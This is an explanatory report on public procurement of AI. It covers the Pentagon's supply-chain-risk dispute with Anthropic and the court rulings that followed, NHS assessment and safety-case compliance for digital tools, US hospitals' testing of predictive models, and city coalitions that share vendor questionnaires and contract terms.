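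Anthropic had different reasons for its two limits. It opposed lethal autonomous warfare mainly because its own training and tests suggested that Claude was not reliable enough. Amodei wrote that some uses were "outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". Evidence could settle much of that disagreement. The department could set a maximum rate for mistaking civilians for fighters, much like the 5% cap on missed emergencies, and test Claude against it. Lin's account does not suggest that either side proposed this.

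Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance would apply even if Claude did the job perfectly. The company argued that Congress wrote the existing laws before AI changed what surveillance could do. A promise to stay within the law gives little protection if the law doesn't yet address the problem. For example, a government agency can lawfully buy some records of people's movements from data brokers. An analyst could study a few of them, but an AI system could combine millions into profiles of nearly everyone in a city.

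A contract also binds the department more firmly than its own rules do. A defense secretary can rewrite the department's policy on autonomous weapons, which as reissued in 2023 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but he would have needed Anthropic's agreement to change the contract.

Even so, the limits were a weak safeguard. Anthropic could not directly see how the department used Claude, so it would have depended on the department to report a breach. The limits would have passed the opening section's test on acceptance if the department had agreed to them, but they would have failed the test on checking. A stronger version would have let someone outside the chain of command, such as an inspector general with a security clearance, examine how the military used the model.

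### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth used two laws to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and a different court reviewed each label. Anthropic sued in both courts on March 9. In April, the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the label it was reviewing. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

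| | Defence purchasing law (Section 3252) | Supply chain law of 2018 (Section 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, add malicious functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, add malicious functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, by 2 votes to 1 |
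| Ruling | August 27, 2026: label unlawful | September 25, 2026: label upheld |

Lin held that Section 3252 covers covert acts such as hacking, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. She also found that the department had skipped required steps. It had not explained why less drastic measures would fail, and Michael had written the risk assessment while negotiating with the company, although the rules gave that job to the under secretary for intelligence. She called the government's broad measures "illegal and baseless". She also struck down the order to contractors and most agencies' compliance with the President's ban. But she accepted that the department could choose any AI vendor it liked.

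The 2018 law is broader. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas held that the department had "ample support" for seeing a risk, because Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and the dispute over the operation abroad had left officials unsure how Claude would perform. The supplier needs no bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as he wrote in a passage that Bot Mutiny quotes. He responded to the argument that installed copies never change by noting that the department can't keep using old models forever.

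Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and thought it covered only deliberately deceptive acts, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Her reading limits the government's power more sensibly, because every large developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and on Katsas's reading a secretary could probably find grounds to exclude almost any of them.

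The two rulings differ more on the facts than on the statutes. Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law. But Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, while Katsas found that it had acted because the company refused an essential contract term.

The timing doesn't show whether Katsas or Lin is right, because Amodei's statement of February 26 was both the refusal and the public criticism. Hegseth's threat two days earlier supports Katsas, since it depended only on whether Anthropic accepted the term. Other evidence supports Lin. The department had accepted the two limits for a long time without calling them a security risk. Michael complained in his memo of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth denounced its ideology. If the department had only wanted different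 terms, it could have ended the contract, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The label under the 2018 law keeps Claude out of the department, and out of contractors' work for the department, unless the court suspends or overturns the label.

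The dispute also affects other government contractors. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, warned of more uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

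### What the other vendors accepted

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the department's break with Anthropic. In a leaked memo to staff, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, dismissed the "safety layer" in that deal as "safety theater". Anthropic competes with OpenAI and had just lost the Pentagon as a customer, so his opinion is weak evidence of what OpenAI agreed to.

In May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational purposes". GovWin's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors* (2026) lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. "Lawful operational purposes" is close to what Anthropic had refused. But a company could accept that phrase and still keep restrictions in its model's training, its filters or another contract clause,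 so the announcement doesn't show that all eight gave up every limit.

The agreements changed the department's bargaining position by making it less likely to depend on one vendor's consent again. When Anthropic was the only supplier to its classified cloud, the concentration index was 100%. With eight equal sellers, it would be 12.5%. Some of the eight, such as Oracle, mainly host other companies' models, and counting only four equal developers would give 25%. Both figures are well below the 46% at which central buying stopped lowering drug prices.

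A buyer in this position can get sellers to drop limits they would all prefer to keep. Suppose five vendors compete for work that brings $100 million in profit, and each thinks its limits are worth $15 million. If all five insist on their limits and the department gives in, each earns $20 million. If one drops its limits while the others hold out, it wins all the work and gains $85 million after subtracting the value of its limits. If all five drop them, each gains $5 million, and a vendor that holds out alone gets nothing. Each vendor does better by dropping its limits whatever the others do, although all five would prefer that nobody did. The ten hospitals in the earlier example had the same problem as buyers. Antitrust law makes it hard for competing vendors to solve it by agreeing on common terms.

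A vendor that refuses a term normally risks losing only the contract, but after the D.C. Circuit's ruling it also risks being blacklisted and losing the business of companies that work for the military. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, though they spoke only for themselves.

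There is less evidence that the department's pressure changed the other vendors' limits. OpenAI removed a general ban on military uses from its policy in January 2024, and in February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. Both changes came before the department began demanding that vendors allow all lawful uses, so some of these companies may have accepted a term that required very little change to their policies.

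Anthropic is the clearest case of a vendor changing its terms under pressure, because it gave up all but two of its restrictions during the negotiations. It kept those two and lost the work, so neither now applies to whichever models the department uses in place of Claude. Anthropic's usual terms still apply to its other customers, because the department could decide only which limits applied to its own purchases.

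### If the department had wanted more testing

The department could use much of the same power to demand better evidence. Hegseth put "any lawful use" into all new AI contracts with one memo, while GSA needed three drafts and six months to settle its clause. A secretary who cared more about testing could order every vendor to let the department test each new version and to report the results of the vendor's internal tests. Every service and command would then have to include that requirement in its contracts.

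Vendors might resist a demand for safety tests more than they resisted the demand to drop limits. Dropping a limit from a contract takes little engineering, while testing costs money and can expose a flaw that frightens other customers. However, competition would help the buyer. If one capable vendor agreed to the tests, the others could no longer threaten to leave the department without AI, much as Ford's willingness to supply airbags made General Motors' refusal matter less. Anthropic had already accepted testing by the department and an 18-month security vetting, neither of which was in dispute. But the court records show no case in which the department made a demanding safety test a condition of a large AI contract and a vendor refused.

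No one has tried the blacklist for this purpose either. Under Katsas's reading of the 2018 law, a secretary might be able to exclude a vendor that changed its models without allowing tests, since untested changes could disrupt a system. Lin's reading of the older law would not allow this. Using the blacklist might also make vendors less candid about their models' failures. In his memo, Michael treated an Anthropic executive's question about how a contractor had used Claude as evidence that the company was hostile, and other vendors may conclude that it is safer to keep their doubts to themselves.

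The assessment framework due in 2027 could provide better evidence of whether the department sets pass marks that some vendors fail, and whether it still buys from those vendors.

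## Do national health systems check AI more thoroughly than separate hospitals?

The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new version of Claude before staff can use it. Hospitals rarely have a tester like that, even in England, where one public service treats nearly everybody. NHS England, which runs the service nationally, writes the assessment forms and sometimes supplies the money, but each hospital trust (a public body that runs one or more hospitals) has to do its own assessment of the product. American hospitals buy separately, and the richer ones and those in larger groups test more. The available figures don't show that England checks AI better or more evenly than the United States.

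### What a supplier has to show the NHS

A company that wants to sell software to the NHS fills in a form called the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC). It covers clinical safety, data protection, technical security, connections to other systems, and ease of use. NHS England's *How to use the DTAC* makes the buying organisation responsible for judging the answers, whatever route it buys through.

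According to its *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC) guidance for buyers and suppliers*, NHS England cut the number of DTAC questions by 25% in February 2026, partly by removing overlaps with other checks. A trust that buys for several others must assess the product for all of them, but the others must still make sure it is fit for use, according to NHS England's *Conduct a DTAC assessment*. They can join the lead trust's assessment or review its paperwork. NHS England doesn't endorse any outside company's DTAC certificates, though it is exploring a certification scheme.

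The safety part of the form is based on two legally binding standards. DCB0129 requires the manufacturer to identify what could go wrong with its product and reduce the risk. DCB0160 requires each organisation that uses the product to do the same for its own setting. A clinical safety officer, who is a clinician trained in digital safety, must carry out each assessment and write it up as a "safety case". The maker of a triage tool could reuse one safety case for every customer, but each hospital would still need its own, because a tool that is safe with an experienced nurse present may not be safe on a screen in an unstaffed waiting room.

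No central body monitors whether anyone does this. For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025) sent freedom-of-information requests to 239 NHS organisations in early 2025. Of these, 178 reported a total of 14,747 digital tools in use, counting a product once for each organisation that used it. In the typical trust, 24.5% of the tools had both safety cases. Across all the organisations, 17.3% of tools had both and 70.1% had neither.

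These figures cover every kind of digital tool, including old ones, so the rate for AI could be higher or lower. They also measure paperwork, and some of the missing documents probably exist. One organisation replied that it didn't ask for the manufacturer's safety case when buying, because suppliers should provide it anyway, and that it kept no record of it. Trusts also counted tools differently, with one reporting three and another 1,115. Grimes and Oskrochi (2025), who both worked on the study, disclosed in *The NHS's digital blind spot* that they sell compliance services. Even so, staff can't consult a missing safety case when the software goes wrong.

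About a quarter of the tools had a manufacturer's safety case, and just over a fifth had the hospital's own. A central library could cheaply supply the missing manufacturers' safety cases, because each is the same for every customer, but it could not supply the hospitals' own, which depend on local staff. The same research team studied those staff in a follow-up that BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* summarised in August 2026. Trusts had the equivalent of 1.3 full-time clinical safety officers on average, and many officers also had another job. Since the average trust in the first study reported 107 tools, each full-time officer would have about 80 to look after, with fewer than three working days a year for each. Those days have to cover the original assessment, every update and any incidents.

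### A register of AI note-takers

AI note-taking software spread through the NHS before many buyers had checked it properly. In June 2025, NHS England's chief clinical information officer warned doctors that products that broke its rules were "still being widely used in clinical practice" (Healthcare Management, *Doctors ‘using unapproved AI software’ to record appointments, investigation reveals*). NHS England then set up a national register of suppliers, which its chief clinical information officer called a "tactical response" (Digital Health, *NHSE to launch national ambient voice technologies registry*).

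NHS England's official notice, *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2025), requires suppliers to send a file that includes a completed DTAC form, proof of registration with the medical device regulator, evidence of benefit in the NHS, an account of the model's accuracy and bias, and videos of up to three minutes showing each function. A central purchasing hub then checks that the file is complete. The register opened in January 2026 with 19 suppliers, according to NHS England's *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026), and had 30 by October.

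Neither the hub nor an outside tester runs the software on sample consultations as part of this process. Note-taking software would suit central testing because anyone with a recording can count what it left out or made up. One set of recordings, covering a good range of accents and medical conditions, would be enough to test all 30 products. If each of England's 124 acute hospital trusts compared three products, they would run 372 tests in total, while a central tester would run 30. The trusts would still have to check how the software worked with their own record systems, but they wouldn't each have to test for errors such as misheard drug names.

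NHS England leaves this checking to the trusts. Its *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* makes the local organisation responsible for all assurance and decision-making. Its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* advises trusts to collect their own monitoring data, separately from the manufacturer's, and to confirm that the product works for patients with different accents. It also limits pilots to four months and warns that trusts may be liable for any harm. This is good advice, but trusts need staff to carry it out.

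| Check | Who produces the evidence | Who examines it |
|---|---|---|
| DTAC form | The supplier | Each organisation that buys |
| Manufacturer's safety case | The supplier's clinical safety officer | The buyer, if it asks for the document |
| Hospital's safety case | The hospital's clinical safety officer | Nobody outside, as a matter of routine |
| Note-taking register | The supplier | The central hub, for completeness only |
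| Monitoring in use | The hospital and the supplier, separately | The hospital |

The hospital's own checks are the only ones in the table that don't start from the supplier's account. But the hospital also wants the software to work, and it is under pressure to deploy it quickly. According to NHS England's *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, national planning rules direct trusts to deploy note-taking software "at pace". The same page cites a study sponsored by NHS England in which the software increased the time clinicians spent directly with patients by 23.5% and shortened appointments by 8.2%. A trust that spends longer on its checks gets those gains later.

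In *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter sent to trusts in July, NHS England and the medical device regulator explained that some products which only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review do not count as medical devices. For those products, the buyer's own checks matter more. They also told trust boards to make sure their contracts give them the right to monitor performance and audit compliance, including when the AI model changes. NHS England asked each trust to obtain these rights separately, so a vendor can refuse trusts one at a time, whereas in the United States GSA put its right to test into one clause for many agencies.

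### Twelve networks buy chest-imaging AI

NHS England took a bigger part in buying AI that reads chest X-rays and CT scans. In July 2023 it launched a £21 million fund for 66 of the 124 acute trusts, grouped into 12 regional imaging networks. Each network ran its own competition among suppliers that had already qualified for a national framework, and all the trusts in a network had to use the winner.

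*Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025) is a study of the purchase as it happened. Between March and September 2024, the team, led from University College London, conducted 51 interviews, observed 57 meetings and other activities, and analysed 166 documents. Ten of the 12 networks took part. One of the other two was having severe trouble with the project and couldn't spare the time, so the study may understate the difficulties.

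NHS England had expected signed contracts by November 2023. The three networks the team studied most closely signed in March, May and September 2024, four to ten months late. Hospitals were due to start using the tools in December 2023, but the first did so in May 2024. By November 2024, 24 of the 66 trusts were using them, and by June 2025, a year and a half after the planned start, 43 were.

Much of the delay arose because a network could choose a product but couldn't sign contracts for its trusts. In some networks, one trust signed a contract that the others adopted. In other networks, each trust did its own contracting. Trusts then ran separate safety and data-protection approvals, and many would not or could not process a form that didn't match their own template. The AI also had to connect to each trust's imaging software, which varied between trusts. One network had already standardised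 its systems, so it did much of this work only once. Every network also had to deal with queries or complaints from losing bidders, and some of these led to legal challenges.

The networks also had difficulty judging the bids. Each received four to nine, 6.6 on average. Some selection panel members doubted they knew enough about AI to tell the bids apart, and several said the volume of technical documents made an informed choice harder. Bidders seldom adapted their plans to the local computer systems, and panel members thought that seeing each tool run on those systems might have helped. All the networks had to consider fairness between groups of patients, but interviewees indicated that this generally didn't change which product won.

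Sixteen suppliers bid, and the ten networks chose only two. Each network's panel assessed 6.6 bids on average, for a total of about 66 assessments. The two chosen products may have been the best, or the panels may have agreed because they saw similar evidence. Networks shared specifications and sample questions, and the suppliers wrote the bids. Ten panels reading much the same documents provide far less assurance than ten tests of the products on different patients.

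Hospitals did the proper testing later. Before going live, project teams tried the chosen tool on old scans and ran it in "shadow mode", with its results kept out of patient care. These checks were the most likely in the programme to expose a fault, and central funding did not remove the need for them. NHS England used its funding to demand a different kind of evidence. It released money only after networks had supplied figures from before the AI arrived, and it wanted new figures every six months afterwards. Seven networks struggled to provide the figures quickly, mostly because the data was held in separate systems.

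Ramsay and colleagues finished too early to see whether the tools helped patients. *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease*, a later summary of the wider evaluation, concludes only that they "may support" effective and efficient services. The evidence is firmer on one of their main functions, moving urgent scans up the queue. A randomised trial in five English trusts found that this did not significantly shorten the time from X-ray to lung cancer diagnosis, although it sped up one part of the process (NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays*). The trial tested prioritisation alone, so the tools may still be useful for helping doctors spot abnormalities. But a national buyer, unlike a single hospital, could sensibly have paid for a trial in five trusts before deciding about the other 61.

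### What American hospitals test

In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Health Affairs, 2025), Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and her colleagues analysed answers from 2,425 American hospitals to a 2023 survey. They found that 65% used predictive models, which estimate, for example, which patients are likely to get worse. Of those hospitals, 61% had tested the models for accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals were more likely to run these tests if they built their own models, had high profit margins or belonged to a larger system.

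The next year's survey gives higher numbers. ONC, the federal office for health information technology, reported in 2025 that 71% of hospitals used predictive models in 2024. Of these, 82% had tested models for accuracy, 74% had tested for bias, and 79% had evaluated or monitored models after installing them. But these figures include hospitals that had tested only a few of their models. Counting only hospitals that had tested all or most of their models, 63% had tested for accuracy and 44% for bias in 2023, very close to Nong's figures. By the same count, 71% had tested for accuracy and 57% for bias in 2024, so testing did improve.

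Very few hospitals reported that they tested nothing. Fifteen per cent didn't know whether anyone had tested their models for accuracy, and 21% didn't know about bias, which leaves about 3% that answered "none" for accuracy and about 5% for bias. The survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's IT. If that person doesn't know whether anyone tested a model, the doctors using it probably don't either.

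ONC also compared hospitals in multi-hospital systems with independent ones. A multi-hospital system resembles a small national health service because it can buy and test AI for all its hospitals. The testing figures below appear to use the stricter count.

| In 2024 | Hospitals in a system | Independent hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Used predictive models | 86% | 37% |
| Users that tested them for accuracy | 76% | 41% |
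| Users that tested them for bias | 62% | 31% |
| Users that monitored them after installation | 62% | 38% |

The testing gap between system and independent hospitals grew quickly between 2023 and 2024. Accuracy testing rose from 66% to 76% in system hospitals and fell from 44% to 41% in independent ones. Bias testing rose from 46% to 62% in system hospitals and barely changed in independent ones.

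Some of this gap comes from money and staff, which hospital systems tend to have more of however they buy. Some may come from the survey's wording. It asked whether anyone had evaluated the models on data from "your hospital or health system", so one test at headquarters could count for every hospital in the group. For-profit hospitals reported the same evaluation rate, 83%, for accuracy and bias, which suggests that a few chains gave the same answers for many hospitals.

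Independent hospitals test a smaller share of their predictive models than hospitals in systems do, but they also use much less AI. About 22% of all independent hospitals used predictive models without having confirmed the accuracy of most of them, compared with about 21% of hospitals in systems. A patient may therefore be about as likely to encounter a mostly untested set of models in either kind of hospital.

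Vendors have done more than buyers to centralise this market. Eighty per cent of the hospitals with predictive models had some from the company that supplied their electronic records. Hospitals on the market-leading records system were more likely than others to use predictive models (90% against 50%) and to test them for accuracy (80% against 52%). If the leading vendor changes a model, a large share of American hospitals may get the change, whether or not anyone negotiated for them as a group.

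Most American hospitals belong to a group purchasing organisation, which negotiates prices that its members can choose to use. These groups get much of their income from fees that suppliers pay as a percentage of sales. They can save hospitals money, but the fees give them little financial reason to hold a product back for more testing. The national survey asked who had developed each hospital's models, not how the hospital bought them, so it can't show whether members of a purchasing group test more or less than other hospitals.

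The United States also has voluntary schemes. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most of the country's hospitals, published guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI, a membership group that includes health systems and technology companies. Hospitals don't have to follow the guidance to keep their accreditation. It recommends seven practices, including assessing bias, monitoring quality after installation and reporting safety problems confidentially so that other hospitals can learn from them. The two organizations planned to add practical handbooks and a voluntary certification.

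Certification of this kind applies mainly to how a hospital manages AI. A hospital could earn it by having a committee and a monitoring plan, without showing that its model for predicting infections works. Hospitals that already have the staff will also find it easiest to get, so it may do little for the independent hospitals that test least. The coalition also offers developers a standard "model card" for describing a model's purpose, data and limits. Like the DTAC form, it gives buyers the vendor's own account in a convenient layout.

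### When the NHS bought for everyone

The NHS has tried buying centrally, with poor results. In 2002 the government began the National Programme for IT, which was meant to give every patient in England an electronic record. It split the country into five regions and gave one main contractor the work in each. The contracts were worth billions of pounds, and few public buyers have had stronger terms on paper, since the NHS paid the contractors largely on delivery of working systems.

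Two of the four contractors left after signing. Accenture withdrew in 2006, after setting aside about $450 million for expected losses, and the NHS ended Fujitsu's contract in 2008 when they could not agree on new terms. Hospitals worked in different ways and had had little say in choosing the software, so it needed expensive changes at many sites. In 2011 the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, concluded that the £2.7 billion spent so far on record systems was not value for money, and the government announced it would dismantle the programme.

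Each additional hospital raised the contractors' cost of complying, as separate testing at each site did in the earlier example, until leaving cost them less than delivering.

Parts of the programme that were much the same everywhere went better. Every acute trust had digital storage for X-rays and scans by the end of 2007, and imaging AI now depends on such systems. The agency running the programme also issued the first versions of the two clinical safety standards in 2009. The standards remained in place after the agency closed, but Oskrochi and colleagues found that trusts have largely had to check their own compliance.

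A newer national purchase, the Federated Data Platform, is less ambitious. In November 2023 NHS England awarded a contract worth up to £330 million over seven years to a group led by Palantir. The platform brings together a trust's existing records, such as those on beds, waiting lists and operating theatres, but doesn't replace its patient record system. NHS England pays for the software, and trusts use it on their own data.

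The platform can also deliver AI tools to every trust at once. *Accident and Emergency Departments* (Ahmed, 2026), a health minister's answer to Parliament, describes one that forecasts emergency arrivals and admissions for each day up to three weeks ahead. This tool is much easier to check than a triage model because the hospital only has to wait and count the patients. A central team could compare the forecasts with the counts at every trust and publish the errors, which would show within months where the tool did badly.

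When asked about AI triage and patient-flow tools in emergency departments, Ahmed said the government didn't know how many there were. If one of those tools turned out to miss heart attacks, officials would first have to ask every trust whether it used the product. A national contract at least gives the buyer a list of places to warn.

### Did central buying improve the checking?

Centralisation has made the questions about AI tools more uniform, but there is little sign that it has made the answers more reliable. English trusts use the same DTAC form and the same two safety standards, but the share of tools with both safety cases was 8% or less in the bottom quarter of trusts and 50% or more in the top quarter. This is hardly more even than the American figures. The NHS has mostly centralised the writing of forms and some of the funding, and left the checking to trusts with too few people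 to do it, so these figures don't show that central checking fails.

The two countries' percentages can't be ranked against each other because they measure different things, and a hospital could do well on either measure and badly on the other. The English figure, 24.5%, is the share of a typical trust's digital tools of all kinds that had two particular documents. The American figure, 71%, is the share of hospitals that said they had tested most of their predictive models for accuracy.

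The American gap between systems and independent hospitals is the best available evidence that joining up leads to more testing, but differences in wealth could also explain it. Nobody seems to have compared how well similar hospitals checked the same AI product when some bought it jointly and others bought it alone. The chest-imaging programme would be a good place to do this. Ten networks chose only two products, 58 acute trusts were outside the programme, and the trusts inside it started at different times, which would allow the kind of comparison that economists made with Consip. Researchers could record whether each trust tested the product on its own patients, what miss rate it found, and how long it took to notice a change after an update.

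The researchers could also give each hospital a test copy of the software that misreads one kind of scan, then count how many hospitals catch the fault before the tool goes live. They could run the same test on American hospitals that use the same records vendor's models, some in hospital systems and some independent.

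## Can cities, states and other small buyers get the same result by acting together?

The United States has about 90,000 local governments, and most of them choose their own software. A town with one IT manager may have to answer the same questions about an AI product as a national health service. Cities and states have responded by sharing questionnaires, contract terms and sometimes whole contracts, while each keeps its own budget. These arrangements have spread fast and persuaded vendors to fill in forms. But there is little sign that they have changed any product, probably because governments share far more paperwork than testing.

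### What separate buyers can do that one cannot

Separate buyers can try many things at once and drop what fails. Colorado's chief information officer, David Edinger, develops dozens of pilot projects and keeps only the best 5%, according to StateScoop's *How to buy AI for government*. He said this raised eyebrows because taxpayers don't want to hear about "failed" projects. A national buyer would probably find it even harder to abandon 95% of its pilots.

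Good contract terms can also start with a single city. In 2018 Amsterdam wrote standard clauses for buying algorithmic systems, which it could try without first persuading EU officials. Those clauses became the basis for the Procurement of AI Community's *Draft EU Clauses* (2023), a template for public bodies across the European Union.

Local staff know things about their own streets and offices that a distant tester doesn't. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024) describes a city whose drone supplier disclosed the limits of its autonomous technology. The city then wrote its rules to keep the drones out of places where they were inaccurate.

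Several buyers also have several chances to catch a fault. Suppose a tool that reviews building permits has a fault that a city's own trial would reveal one time in five. If ten cities run trials on their own files, the chance that at least one finds the fault is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, which is better than a central tester who would find it 80% of the time. But the trials have to be different. Ten cities that read the same vendor's brochure will all miss the same fault, and the ten English imaging networks took roughly this risk when they compared similar bids. The city that finds the fault also has to tell the other nine, or each of them still has only a 20% chance of finding out.

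When governments buy separately, one buyer's mistake need not spread to the others. Between 2013 and 2015, a system that Michigan had bought to detect unemployment fraud wrongly accused more than 34,000 people. *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (Kim and Kesari, 2026) puts its false-positive rate at 93%. The damage stayed within one state's programme, but local control did not help Michigan notice it sooner. The state's contract had no meaningful terms on bias testing or independent audits, and the false accusations went on for two years.

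### How seven American cities buy AI

Johnson and colleagues interviewed 19 employees in seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024, and read the cities' purchasing handbooks and templates. Most of the employees worked in IT or innovation departments. The researchers found them through personal contacts because some officials would not speak openly to strangers. The sample leans toward large cities, so small towns probably have less expertise than these results suggest. Even in this group, five of the seven cities could not build AI systems themselves.

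When a city runs a full competition, it publishes its requirements, scores the proposals and negotiates a contract. Cities get much of their AI without these steps. Employees can buy a cheap tool with a government payment card, accept a free one, or join a contract that another government has already signed. One procurement director explained that spending thresholds sort purchases by risk, on the assumption that expensive ones are riskier. That assumption is reasonable for school buses, but cheap AI tools can also be risky. One of the cities ran a generative AI pilot for $5, and in another, an employee used a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' private information to its maker.

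Johnson and colleagues conclude that most AI reaches cities by these side routes, though they base this on what employees told them and did not count purchases. StateScoop reports that the Open Contracting Partnership, a nonprofit, heard much the same from more than 50 procurement experts around the world. A safety clause in a city's standard contract can't affect a tool the city gets without a contract.

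Three of the seven cities had therefore set up a separate AI review, in which IT staff look at any tool a colleague wants, including free ones. One city built the review into its existing purchasing system, which made staff fairly confident that they would catch every AI product. Few other cities had such a centralized system. LAist's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) shows that larger governments also lose track of their AI tools. California officials reported six high-risk systems in 2026, a year after reporting none.

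Employees who did ask questions often got no useful answers. Vendors cited intellectual property when they refused to complete questionnaires, break down accuracy by demographic group, or explain whether they would train models on the city's data. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes a seller of translation software that called its accuracy figure proprietary during a competitive bid, even though the agency had to compare bidders' accuracy. Some of the 19 employees praised open and helpful vendors, but the researchers heard many more stories of unhelpful ones.

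Existing suppliers also caused trouble by adding AI features to software that cities already used. Employees in several cities struggled to switch these features off. One city was uncomfortable with Zoom's AI note-taker and stopped paying for Zoom, which it could do because other companies also sell video calls. A city that relies on one company for its email, documents and calendars can't credibly threaten to leave.

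One city did better than others without being larger. Its IT director, given the pseudonym Rebecca, asked a vendor for basic information about its model's performance and was told it was "proprietary". The city had made AI reviews compulsory and treated that answer as unacceptable, so she refused the purchase. In other cities reviewers could only advise, and many purchases went ahead after vendors had failed to meet the city's standards. In the earlier formula, giving reviewers a veto raises the chance that the buyer will leave, and it costs a city no money. But Rebecca's refusal kept the doubtful product out of her own city only, and the vendor could still sell it to others.

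A veto also requires someone who can tell a good answer from a bad one. A privacy specialist in another city asked vendors for a statistical measure of how well their models fit the data, then did not know what value would be good enough. Most guides for public buyers leave such thresholds to each city. That respects local choice, but hundreds of cities then have to work out their own version of the 5% cap on missed emergencies, often with nobody trained to do it.

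### One questionnaire for every vendor

Companies were similarly hesitant to answer when staff in San José, California, asked about privacy and the use of data, and officials elsewhere had the same complaint (City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*). In November 2023, about 50 agencies met to address the problem together. The resulting GovAI Coalition published its first templates the following March. By August 2025, it counted more than 850 member agencies. Kim and Kesari put the figure at 900 in June 2026, two months after San José's council agreed to turn the coalition into an independent nonprofit.

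The coalition's best-known tool is the AI FactSheet, a set of 23 open questions on topics such as a system's training data and performance. Vendors that join the coalition's registry pledge to complete a FactSheet for each AI system they plan to sell to governments and to keep the FactSheet up to date. The coalition publishes many of the answers in a searchable list.

*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines how well this works and reports that more than 300 public bodies use the FactSheet. The researchers collected the 39 FactSheets that vendors had submitted to the coalition by October 2025 and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two of the researchers then scored the vendors' answers from 1 to 3, using a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group.

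Vendors did best at explaining what their tools were for, with 16 of the 39 getting full marks. They did much worse on the questions that matter most for safety. On training data, 22 got the lowest score, with answers such as "tens of thousands of images" that did not identify the images. On performance, 21 gave no results, and 18 of these named a measure, such as accuracy, without a number. One vendor that gave a number claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the test. No vendor reported results on a public dataset, so a buyer could not compare two products even when both had figures.

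These vendors had chosen to submit a FactSheet, so the average seller to local government may disclose even less. The researchers volunteered in the coalition and attended its meetings, which gave them a reason to judge the FactSheet favorably and makes their criticism more convincing.

The interviews suggest why vendors' answers contain so little detail. Many vendors treat the FactSheet as an advertisement because the coalition's list works as a marketplace. When asked about performance, one reported that staff spent 70 to 90% less time writing reports. Vendors also assume that whatever they tell a government will become public through records requests, and small firms especially worry that competitors will read it. Some vendors don't have the information because the larger developer whose model they build on hasn't told them how it was trained.

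The coalition has succeeded in putting the same questions to many vendors, but it checks their FactSheets mostly for completeness. The Italian bodies that learned from Consip's prices could compare them directly with what they were paying, while a city can't make such a comparison when a vendor claims "high accuracy".

Kuehnert and colleagues still think the form is useful for starting a conversation. One agency told its vendor to do the best it could, got an imperfect answer, and worked with the vendor from there. The researchers present this as a way for the two sides to improve a system together, but they don't describe a specific change to the product or say whether other customers got it. They advise the coalition not to certify products based on FactSheets alone, and suggest adding independent audits, pilots and exchanges of experience between buyers.

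A shared test would be the most valuable of these additions. Cities need to know many of the same things about a chatbot that answers residents' questions, such as whether it invents rules or gives wrong deadlines. If the coalition's 900 agencies split the cost of a $3 million test package like the one in the earlier example, each would pay about $3,300. Each city would still need to check the chatbot against its own rules. At least one city already tests its gunshot detection system itself because the vendor neither shared results nor explained how to measure them. If that city published its measures, other cities using the system could start from them.

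### Contracts that governments copy

The coalition also offers a Vendor Agreement, an addendum that a city can attach to a contract. It requires the vendor to plan for AI incidents, fix them, and give the government a way to monitor and audit performance. These terms are stronger than questions because a city can enforce them. However, most of the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied planned to use only the terms they cared about most. A vendor then faces different terms from each city, which is the problem a common template should solve.

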